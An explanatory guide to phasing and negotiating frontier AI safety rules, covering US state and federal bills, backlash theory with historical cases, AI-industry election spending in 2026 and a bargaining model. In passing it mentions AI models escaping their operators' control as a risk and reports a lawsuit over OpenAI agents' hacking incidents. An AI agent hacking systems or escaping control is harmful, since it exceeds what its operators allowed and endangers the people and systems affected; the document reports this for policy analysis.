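# How to Phase and Negotiate AI Safety Rules Without Provoking Backlash

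## Who makes AI safety rules and why the order matters

AI safety rules are requirements that aim to keep the most capable AI models from causing severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a large cyberattack or escaping their operators' control. A rule can begin as a company's promise, a regulator's standard or a statute. Nearly all of these rules apply to frontier developers, or labs, the small group of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Each statute has its own definition of that group. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places heavier duties only on those with revenues above $500 million a year. The law targets "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute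 to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

The order in which companies, regulators and legislatures act matters because early rules shape later ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by California's governor, warned that early governance choices "can create enduring path dependencies". This has happened in the US states. The first version of New York's RAISE Act defined a large developer by computing power. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, legislators then replaced that definition with the revenue threshold from California's earlier law. A Massachusetts bill uses the same threshold.

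### What each institution can do

A developer can adopt its own safety rules quickly because it needs nobody's permission. In May 2024, twenty AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to assess and limit severe risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine such texts by the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that the companies and their hosts settled the wording in the weeks before a summit. But a company can usually change a promise it wrote alone, and whether it keeps that promise depends largely on its own will. CSIS cites an outside tracker of the Seoul promises that gave one signatory, Anthropic, a B– and the other leading labs a C or worse.

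SB 53 leaves much of this freedom in place. A large developer in California may make material changes to its own safety plan as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. But it can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking the plan while it is in effect.

A regulator has specialist staff and can settle details that a legislature would never get to, but it holds only the powers that the legislature has delegated to it, and those vary a lot. The New York Department of Financial Services has broad authority to write and enforce rules under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Its guidance already sets quarterly deadlines for the risk summaries that labs must file, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes. California's Department of Technology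 has much less power. It reviews each year whether the legal definition of a frontier model still fits the technology, but it can only send the legislature a recommendation. The European AI Office, by contrast, can itself place a model under the EU's strictest tier even when the model falls below the computing threshold.

A legislature can give a regulator the power to adjust a rule in only one direction. The FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in Congress, would let a new Commerce Department official change the thresholds that decide which labs the law covers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, lists a power to raise those thresholds but none to lower them. If the final text matched the summary, the regulator could release companies from the law but not bring new ones in.

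An agency with no delegated power needs developers' consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, tests models before release because five developers have agreed to let it. But where the executive already has a power, it can act faster than any other rule-maker. In June 2026 the federal government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, although Congress had passed no frontier AI law.

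Only a legislature can compel a company without its consent. It can create fines, give employees a right to sue and give powers to a regulator, but legislation takes time. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) records that California's SB 53 was introduced on January 7, 2025 and enacted on September 29. That was quick, but it was the state's second attempt. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and its first duties do not begin until January 1, 2027.

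Congress has been slower. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it up. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven bills from the package cleared the House Science Committee in July but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process".

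### Terms for agreement and resistance

Consent here means that a party able to block or undo a rule accepts it enough not to do so, even if it disagrees with the rule. For example, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 because legislators had promised her amendments, even though she complained in writing that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

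Backlash is organised opposition, provoked by a rule or an attempt to make one, that threatens to stop, weaken or repeal the rule. SB 1047, the stricter California bill that preceded SB 53, met heavy resistance from industry, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A law is still at risk after it is signed. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

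Policy sequencing means ordering measures so that each one makes the next, usually stricter measure easier to adopt. SB 53 fits this pattern because it required a document that the major labs were already publishing voluntarily.

Three more terms describe who writes the rules. Self-regulation covers rules that firms or their associations write and enforce for themselves, such as the safety plans that labs published before any statute required them. In co-regulation, private bodies write or check the rules under the powers, approval or supervision of the state. The EU AI Act takes this approach to frontier models. It sets out four broad duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice details measures that companies can sign up to. In negotiated rulemaking, an agency and the affected parties seek consensus on a draft rule before the agency formally proposes it. For example, the US Department of Education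 must negotiate with colleges, students and other interested groups before it proposes most rules on federal student aid.

### Duties from lightest to heaviest

A useful way to rank safety duties is by how much control over decisions about a model each one takes from the developer. Ranking by cost would give a somewhat different order.

The lightest requirement is the published safety framework, a developer's written plan for identifying, measuring and limiting severe risks from its models. SB 53 lists ten subjects the plan must address, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards that apply once a model reaches them, and the protection of model weights (the numerical parameters that hold what the model has learned). The statute doesn't set any thresholds itself. It imposes a transparency duty, which means developers must publish or report their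 safety practices but don't have to meet a set level of safety. A lab with lax thresholds therefore complies as long as it describes them honestly and sticks to them.

Incident reporting rules require developers to tell the authorities when something goes wrong. California allows 15 days and New York 72 hours, and both shorten the period to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a hostile state stole a lab's most dangerous model, the lab would not have to report the theft to California as a critical safety incident until someone was hurt or killed.

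Whistleblower protection lets information leave the company without management's approval. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees working on critical safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the employer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report. CSIS describes such protections as cheap and effective, but New York's legislators removed them from the RAISE Act.

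Outside audits are done by people the developer does not employ, and they come in two kinds. A compliance audit checks whether a lab followed its own framework. An evaluation of the model or its safeguards, which is much more intrusive, tests whether they are safe enough. The FRONTIER Act would require both. Large developers would undergo a yearly compliance audit, and the very largest would also have to retain an independent verification organization, a government-licensed private body, to judge continuously whether their safeguards are adequate. The state laws differ on audits. California and New York only require labs to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, whereas Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits.

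Pre-release approval means a developer may not put a model on the market until an authority agrees, which is how most countries treat new medicines. OpenAI argued for licensing powerful models in 2023. The idea came back in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. A senior White House adviser spoke of releasing models only "after they've been proven safe", but the executive order that followed in June set up a voluntary scheme. None of the laws in the table below requires pre-release approval for a frontier model.

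The heaviest power is the power to halt a model already in development or in use. SB 1047's shutdown provision was among the most disputed parts of the bill. CSIS, whose survey runs to June 2026, found no such provision in the newer state bills and concluded that the idea had lost traction. In July, however, members of Congress introduced two bills that would create halting powers. The FRONTIER Act would give them to the Secretary of Commerce. The AI Kill Switch Act would give them to the Department of Homeland Security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

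### The main instruments as of December 2026

Of the three state laws, only California's is already in effect. The Illinois and New York laws take effect at the beginning of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* and Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The White House accord is a set of promises that six technology companies signed with President Trump, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

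| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enacted June 2024; duties start in stages | Binding, with a voluntary code for the detail | Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025; in force since January 2026 | Binding | Safety framework, incident reporting, whistleblower protection |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026; in force from January 2027 | Binding | Safety framework, incident reporting, registration |
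| Illinois SB 315 | In force from early 2027 | Binding | Safety framework, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, outside audit |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Voluntary | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Introduced July 2026 | None yet; in committee | Safety framework, incident reporting, outside audit, power to halt |
| AI Kill Switch Act (federal bill) | Introduced July 2026 | None yet; in committee | Incident reporting, power to halt |

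### The price of consent

Winning consent for AI safety rules takes time and weakens them, as it did in New York. Between the signing in December 2025 and the final text in March 2026, legislators cut the maximum fines by 90%, leaving a limit of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They also put off enforcement until January 2027. The final law omitted a requirement for outside evaluation, which had already met fierce opposition. AI development continued in the meantime, and Anthropic gave a restricted set of users access to Mythos in April 2026, a few weeks after Hochul signed the final text and almost nine months before any lab would have to report to New York.

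A modest first rule is easy to defend if a stronger one follows, as some New York legislators expect. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes a bill, nicknamed RAISE Act 2.0, that would charge fines by the day and require annual outside audits. Its sponsors proposed it before the original act took effect. However, it is still only a bill, and it would restore the kind of outside check that opponents removed last time. The California Legislature similarly wrote in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

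A first rule can also block later ones. SB 53 does this on a small scale by barring California's cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would do the same to states through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. States could impose no "new substantive obligations" on transparency, audits or incident reporting in this area. An earlier draft, from June, would have displaced state laws on model development for three years, with an option for Congress to renew. In a debate on preemption, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said of a three-year clause, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

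Industry has a real argument for uniform rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said in the same debate that conflicting state requirements weigh most on smaller businesses and that companies need one consistent national standard. Uniformity may also be the best thing Congress can offer the labs in exchange for their consent to audits. In November Trahan proposed a version that would leave stricter state laws in place, though she has published no bill text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. If she does, the bill would leave more room for stronger rules later but may lose some of the consent it needs now. If the original clause prevails, a concession the labs win now could bind every state until Congress legislates again.

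## Find out what provokes backlash

Opponents can weaken a safety rule at almost any stage, so it helps to work out who they will be while the text is still easy to change. Opposition can come from the regulated industry, a higher authority, a later legislature, or the public.

Companies are usually the first to organise because they follow drafts closely and know what compliance would cost them. They can lobby, as they did against SB 1047, and can also advertise, sue and fund candidates.

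A higher authority or a later legislature can reverse a rule without much of a campaign. President Biden's 2023 executive order made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, the AI policy researcher Anton Leicht (2024) warned that the order was in danger because its supporters had not protected it from partisan attack. Donald Trump revoked it the following month, on the first day of his second term.

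People may resent AI rules that intrude on their daily lives, or resent a government that lets AI companies do as they like. Anger at too little regulation can help a safety bill pass, but it can also lead legislators to favor the restriction voters notice most, even if another would reduce risk more.

### When a policy creates its own opponents

In *Countermobilization*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik (2023) argues that policies provoke backlash when they impose losses, overreach or challenge arrangements that people value. But a loss does not always lead to a campaign. SoRelle (2025) explains in a review of the book that Patashnik thinks opponents also need the means to organise and an opportunity to win.

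The motive for backlash comes mostly from the policy's design. People have reason to fight a rule when they can see that it takes something substantial from them, and more reason when the loss falls on a small group. If a testing requirement costs five labs $20 million each, every lab has good reason to hire lobbyists. If the same $100 million fell evenly on several hundred million users, each would lose less than a dollar and few would notice.

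Opponents' means are money, staff and existing organisations. Their opportunities are the places where they can block or undo a rule, and the United States has many. A company that loses in a state legislature can try the governor, then the courts, then Congress.

Party politics makes backlash easier to provoke. When a party's leaders attack a policy, voters who have never read it get a reason to dislike it, and its opponents gain allies in office. Patashnik told the podcast Trending Globally that the growing threat of backlash is "a byproduct of dissensus and polarization". His evidence includes a collection of *New York Times* articles from 1960 to 2019, in which backlash becomes more common after the 1970s and comes mainly from conservatives. A count of newspaper articles also reflects changes in what journalists call a backlash, so the case studies are probably stronger evidence. They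 include costly policies that provoked no sustained opposition, such as the savings and loan bailout.

SoRelle objects that Patashnik's definition includes much of ordinary politics. An interest group that lobbies to avoid losing money is behaving as most theories of politics predict, and she suggests reserving "backlash" for reactions to a loss of status. A campaign that kills an AI bill matters to the bill's drafter whatever it is called, but her distinction helps in choosing a response. A drafter can often reduce a financial loss with a longer deadline or an exemption. It is much harder to satisfy people who think a rule treats them as dangerous or puts an outsider in charge of their work.

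### The seat-belt interlock

In the early 1970s the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wanted to protect the many Americans who did not wear seat belts. For cars built from August 1973, it gave manufacturers a choice between automatic protection, such as airbags, and an ignition interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had buckled up. Ford had promoted the interlock as an alternative to airbags, and almost all 1974 models came with one.

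Drivers hated the interlock, because a bag of groceries or a dog on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting. In October 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks, or warning buzzers that lasted more than eight seconds. It also gave itself a procedure for vetoing future airbag rules, so anger at the interlock weakened NHTSA's power to require airbags, which were a better device.

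Patashnik's account explains well why drivers objected. The loss was small, but they met it every time they got into the car. The account explains less well how they succeeded. They had no national campaign and didn't need one, because complaints to Congress were enough and a vehicle safety bill was already moving. The issue also didn't divide the parties.

The rule failed even though the carmakers had consented to it, because the burden fell on their customers. A drafter who negotiates only with AI labs could make the same mistake. Labs might readily accept a duty to verify the identity of everyone who uses a powerful model, and the backlash would come from the users.

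NHTSA could have started with government fleets, given private drivers an override, and used only a light and a short buzzer until more people routinely wore belts. In 1984, its parent department took a more gradual approach, requiring automatic belts or airbags in 10% of cars for the 1987 model year, then 25%, then 40%, and in all cars by the 1990 model year. That rule lasted, though phasing may not be the only reason, since states also began to require belt use in 1984 and public attitudes were changing.

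### The ergonomics rule

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its ergonomics standard in November 2000, after about a decade of work. The rule aimed to prevent injuries from repetitive motion and heavy lifting. It covered most workplaces outside construction, farming and shipping, and OSHA estimated it would cost employers about $4.5 billion a year. Business groups said the true cost would be many times higher. They also objected to a requirement that employers keep paying injured workers most of their wages for up to 90 days, which they saw as interfering with state workers' compensation systems.

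Every part of the theory applies to OSHA's ergonomics standard. The losers were employers in nearly every industry, whose existing national associations had persuaded Congress to block the rule for several years in the 1990s. The change of president gave them an opportunity to overturn it. The Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel a recent regulation by simple majority, with no filibuster in the Senate. In March 2001 all fifty Republican senators and six Democrats voted to repeal the standard, the House agreed, and President Bush signed the repeal. The act also bars an agency from reissuing a cancelled rule in substantially the same form unless Congress authorises it, and OSHA has never issued another general ergonomics standard.

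The timing also left the rule without defenders. It took effect four days before Bush's inauguration, but most employers' duties were not due to begin until October 2001. No worker had yet benefited from it, so nobody had anything concrete to lose when Congress repealed it.

OSHA could have begun with the industries that had the worst injury rates, such as meatpacking and nursing homes, and left the pay guarantee for later. A narrower rule would have had fewer opponents and might have been ready sooner. But Congress had held up work on the rule for years, so OSHA only partly controlled when it came out. Employers might also have fought even a narrow rule as a first step toward a broad one.

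### AI money in the 2026 midterms

In 2025, the AI industry built its own organisation to fight regulation. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. It launched in August, modelled on a cryptocurrency group that had spent tens of millions of dollars rewarding allies and punishing opponents in 2024 (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Public First, a rival network that favours stricter rules, followed within months. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded it (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

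NDTV Profit (2026) published Bloomberg's count of what the two networks spent and won. Two of the races with Leading the Future's candidates were still undecided at the time.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation that gives developers more freedom | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Prominent donors | Investor Marc Andreessen; OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei; other safety advocates |
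| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own figures |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |

Anthropic's own role is less clear. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Public First Action, part of the Public First network, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the use of its gifts on elections, but this condition may make little difference, since a gift that pays for other work frees other donors' money for campaigns. Either way, the AI industry did not act as one bloc, because a leading lab funded the side that wanted more regulation.

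Leading the Future's higher win rate is weak evidence that voters liked its views. The network backed many candidates in safe seats, and House incumbents usually win more than 90% of their races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises his analysis, reports that the network had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 and still had $34 million.

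When Leading the Future took risks, it mostly lost. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that the network and a closely linked group put $4.8 million into the campaign of Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. She lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Republicans the network backed in competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina also lost, according to *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* (Daily Caller News Foundation).

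Many of the ads also had little to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Both came from arms of Leading the Future. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) found that Public First's affiliates ran similarly generic ads. Voters who saw such ads could hardly have been judging AI policy.

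Some candidates didn't commit to their backers' policy. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who later endorsed state AI regulation. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that Public First also ran ads for him, citing his apparent opposition to federal preemption.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

The two networks fought most directly over Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act. He ran for Congress in a Manhattan district, and Leading the Future made him its first target. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that safety groups spent $19 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Other counts are lower. NDTV Profit gives $15 million on Bores's side, and Sledge puts the two networks' combined total at $21.3 million. Bores lost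 the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote.

It is hard to attribute Bores's loss to the attack, since Rogelberg notes that observers expected Lasher to win and that former mayor Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million to support him. The attack may even have helped Bores. Near the start of the fight, Weigel (2025) wrote in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores had been far from the lead when the group attacked him, and that the attention had boosted his campaign. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and came "within a few thousand votes" of the seat. Calvin has an interest in saying so, but Weigel had said much the same seven months earlier. Public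 First's millions could also explain much of Bores's rise.

The industry also did not get a friendlier nominee. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and unlike Bores he supports a moratorium on new data centers. Dean Ball, a commentator who wants the "AI-optimist side" to do better, suggested that Lasher could be worse for the industry, according to an article carried by Encode AI. The victory also cost the industry donations. According to NDTV Profit, Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI employees, and the network's only named Democratic donor said he would not give again.

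Leading the Future may have meant its spending to influence other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal that legislators who write AI laws without the industry's input can expect to become targets. Win rates can't measure this effect, because a bill that a legislator quietly drops doesn't show up in election results.

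Several legislators carried on and won their elections. The White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, to drop an AI transparency bill, but he won his state Senate race in June after campaigning against AI super PAC money. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, both won seats in Congress. Their wins show that taking on the industry need not end a career, but these legislators were also the least likely to have been frightened off.

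### What voters were angry about

Support for regulation was broad well before the election. Gold cites a Gallup poll from September 2025 in which 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly. In a Pew survey that autumn, nearly equal shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. But few people treated AI as a priority. Rogelberg cites research by Blue Rose, a polling firm, in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, though it had risen in importance faster than any other.

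Two-thirds of voters in NBC's midterm exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that in the same poll, 23% called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes that combined 56% as referring to "AI and data centers". This difference matters because someone worried about a data center near their home may have no view on how labs test their models.

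Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but the national swing to Democrats makes that claim hard to test. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and 89% of voters called the cost of living a crucial or major factor, according to Hindustan Times' *How Democrats Coalesced Around the Economy to Pull Off a Stunning Victory* (2026). Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that roughly four in ten of about 80,000 voters polled said they were voting to express opposition to Trump.

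One rough check is to compare candidates from different parties who had the same backer. Republicans backed by Leading the Future lost competitive races, while Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat it had supported in his primary, held a closely fought seat in Florida. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First also did better with Democrats and that several Republicans it supported lost. These races are too few to settle anything, but party seems to have mattered more than either network's position on AI.

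The local votes on data centers are cleaner evidence, since voters were deciding only about data centers. The Free Press Journal cites a count of 41 measures in ten states, and the industry won only one. These places were not typical, because a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where local opposition is already strong. But the opposition crossed party lines. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans also opposed a new data center in their area, even as they voted for Republican candidates.

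People's objections to data centers had little to do with frontier models. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% of whom opposed data centers in their communities. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Opponents were more likely to favour Democratic candidates, even after the researchers took party, ideology and demographics into account. That doesn't prove that data centers changed how people voted, because Democratic candidates had campaigned against them for months and some voters may have adopted the view of a candidate they already preferred.

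Data centers may therefore have helped some Democrats, but the election was not a vote for or against safety frameworks, audits or incident reports. None of these would lower an electricity bill or save a town's water. A legislator could still use the anger over data centers to pass a safety bill, and members of Congress may now fear voters more than they fear super PACs, as the progressive policy adviser Alex Jacquez argued to Bloomberg. But voters who wanted relief from data centers would have little reason to defend an audit requirement if the industry later tried to weaken it.

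### Did safety advocates make the issue partisan?

Leicht argued in December 2024 that advocates had caused some of their own trouble. In Europe, they wanted rules for general-purpose models but ended up defending the whole AI Act, including parts that industry and the right disliked. In California, SB 1047 won the endorsement of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and opponents could easily say that the union only wanted to slow AI down to protect jobs. When advocates allied with the labs, critics described safety testing as a way for big developers to shut out competitors.

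Leicht also thought that early attempts at binding rules had given opponents practice. Critics of SB 1047 kept campaigning even after winning substantial concessions, and he predicted that they would be more effective next time because they already knew each other and their best arguments. Safety rules were an easy target because their costs are immediate, while their benefit is the absence of a future disaster. He would have preferred to use the initial political attention to build government institutes with technical expertise, which attract less resistance than binding rules.

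Events since then support part of this. Leading the Future appeared eight months later, and Kovacevich thinks its founders were responding directly to Anthropic's work on state laws. The US institute that Leicht praised has also outlasted the executive order. The Trump administration kept it and renamed it CAISI.

However, advocates had allies in both parties. Leicht acknowledged that SB 1047 had vocal supporters across the political spectrum, and a Republican helped found Public First. In July 2026 Public First Action announced $15 million for a dozen Republican members of Congress. The polls from 2025 show no partisan gap in worry about AI, so if the advocates' alliances did make the issue partisan, they had not yet done so among ordinary voters. Investors who expected regulation to cost them money would probably have organised against it regardless of who its supporters' allies were. Leicht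 also accepts that waiting for a better moment makes sense only if the danger grows gradually enough that there is some warning first.

The advocates' alliances probably gave opponents better arguments but did not create the opposition. The risk of a partisan split is greater now than when Leicht wrote. Trump has championed data centers, and many Democrats have won by attacking them. In June 2026, two Democratic operatives founded another pro-regulation super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, with support from union members and AI safety researchers. Republicans who worry about AI will find it harder to vote for safety bills if those bills look like part of the Democratic campaign against data centers. Leading the Future's spokesman has pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

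### A checklist for predicting opposition

These questions work best when asked about one duty at a time, because a single bill can contain a reporting rule that nobody minds and an audit rule that several companies will fight.

1. Who loses money, control or convenience? Include users, investors and small developers as well as the labs. The interlock failed because of people who had no part in agreeing to it.
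2. How soon will they notice, and will anyone see a benefit by then? A duty to report serious incidents costs little until something goes wrong. Pre-release approval could delay every launch from its first day.
3. Do the losers already have money and an organisation? Leading the Future says it will keep spending in the 2028 campaign, so a new bill may face a funded opponent before it has a number.
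4. Does the duty divide the industry? A lab that already does what the rule requires has less reason to fight it and may want its competitors to do the same.
5. Would a concession satisfy the opponents? A longer deadline may be enough for a company worried about cost. It won't be enough for one that objects to giving the government any say over its releases.
6. Where could they undo the rule, and when does power next change hands? For a federal regulation, check whether a new Congress could still cancel it by simple majority.
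7. Has a party leader taken a side? If so, expect opposition from people the duty doesn't affect, and look for a sponsor in the other party before publishing the text.
8. Who would defend the rule in its first year? If the only answer is people who might avoid some future harm, start with a part of the rule that gives somebody a benefit early, such as whistleblower protection for lab employees.

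## Decide which institution moves first

Once a sponsor knows where opposition will come from, it can decide which institution should make the first rule. The choice depends on which opponents can block a rule and what they would face instead if they did.

### Map who can say no

A blocker can stop a rule by withholding something it needs, such as a vote or a signature, while most opponents can only make it harder to pass. For a state bill, the blockers usually include the chairs of the committees that must hear it, a majority in each chamber, and the governor. For a federal bill, any 41 senators willing to filibuster can also block it.

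Institutions outside the legislature can also block rules that depend on testing. An agency that tests models by agreement can't start until the developer provides the model, and the developer's own government may object, as British officials found in September 2026.

The next step is to write down what each blocker would face after refusing. Some rules or commitments will usually still be in place. If a governor vetoes a safety bill, the labs carry on under their own voluntary plans. If Congress rejects a federal bill, the labs still have to comply with the laws of California, Illinois and New York. A blocker who dislikes a proposal may still accept it because the alternative is worse.

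### The agenda-setter model

The economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal turned this idea into a model in 1978. They applied it to school budgets in Oregon, where officials proposed a sum and voters could only say yes or no. If voters said no, the schools could be left with a much lower sum fixed by law. The lower that sum was, the bigger the budget voters would approve.

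In the model, a sponsor makes one take-it-or-leave-it proposal, and the blocker accepts any proposal at least as close to its ideal as the status quo is. Suppose we rate the strictness of safety rules from 0 (no rule) to 10. If the blocker's ideal is *g* and the status quo is a lower number *q*, the strictest rule it will accept is 2*g* − *q*, which is as far above the ideal as the status quo is below it.

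If no rules are in place, a governor whose ideal strictness is 4 will sign anything up to 8, because 8 is no further from 4 than 0 is. If developers first adopt voluntary rules at 2, a veto leaves her only two points short of her ideal, so she will sign nothing stricter than 6. But if she sees developers run safety tests under those rules without delaying their products, her ideal might rise to 5, which would bring her limit back up to 8.

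| Situation | Status quo | Governor's ideal | Strictest law she signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules yet | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Developers adopt voluntary rules | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Experience also changes her mind | 2 | 5 | 8 |

Voluntary action can therefore help or hinder a later law. The governor's limit falls by one for each point of voluntary strictness and rises by two for each point her ideal rises. Voluntary rules worth 2 leave room for a stricter law than before only if they raise her ideal by more than 1. If she instead concluded from the labs' own tests that little more was necessary, and her ideal fell to 3, she would sign nothing above 4.

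The limit matters only to a sponsor who wants to go beyond it. A sponsor whose ideal is 5 can get 5 in every row of the table and has no reason to discourage voluntary rules.

When several people can block a bill, the lowest limit among them determines what can pass. Suppose a committee chair has an ideal of 3. With no rules in place he accepts up to 6, but after the voluntary rules he accepts only up to 4. The governor's change of mind then doesn't help unless the chair changes his mind too. Sponsors who hope experience with voluntary rules will build support should ask whether it is likely to persuade the most reluctant blocker.

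### Where the model breaks down

Real rules don't fit on one scale. A sponsor might rate both an audit requirement and a 24-hour reporting deadline at 6, but a governor could sign one and veto the other. Sponsors can therefore bargain in a way the model leaves out, by dropping the part a blocker opposes and strengthening another.

The model also assumes that the sponsor knows what the blocker wants, but a governor who would sign an 8 has good reason to say that 5 is her maximum. Overestimating her limit hurts the sponsor much more than underestimating it. If her limit is 8, a sponsor who asks for 7 gives up one point, while a sponsor who asks for 9 gets a veto and ends up with 0.

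Few proposals are take-it-or-leave-it, either. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act only after legislators promised to amend it. The model is best for predicting which way a change in the status quo will push a blocker. Its numbers are invented, so they are not suitable for measuring a real governor.

### Four possible orders

| Who moves first | Speed | Expertise | Legitimacy | Durability | How it tends to fail |
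|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, with law after | Weeks to months | High, since they know their own models | Low, since they judge themselves | Low, since a company can change its promise | The law never follows |
| Regulator | Months to build a team | Grows with each model it tests | Moderate, as a public body without a mandate of its own | Depends on budgets and goodwill | Access or independence disappears |
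| Legislature, with details delegated | Often more than a year | Low in the statute, higher in the agency | High | High, since repeal takes another law | The agency lacks money, staff or power to fill in the details |
| Executive | Days to months | Varies with the agencies involved | Contested, because one branch acts alone | Low, since a successor can revoke it | The next leader cancels it |

Developers can agree to measures that a legislature would need years to specify. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements offering four outside evaluators access to unfinished models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But OpenAI chose the evaluators, and one of them, Goodfire, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The offer came the same week that California sued the company over its agents' hacking incidents, so it partly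 shows how the threat of law shapes what firms offer.

A legislature that acts first can write broad duties and leave the details to specialists. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper drawn up with people from industry, universities and civil society, recommended this for Britain, starting with a narrow bill covering only well-resourced developers. Agencies would decide the thresholds, evaluators' access to models, and the format of reports, because the science of testing was changing too fast to fix these in a statute. The EU AI Act and its code of practice follow the same pattern.

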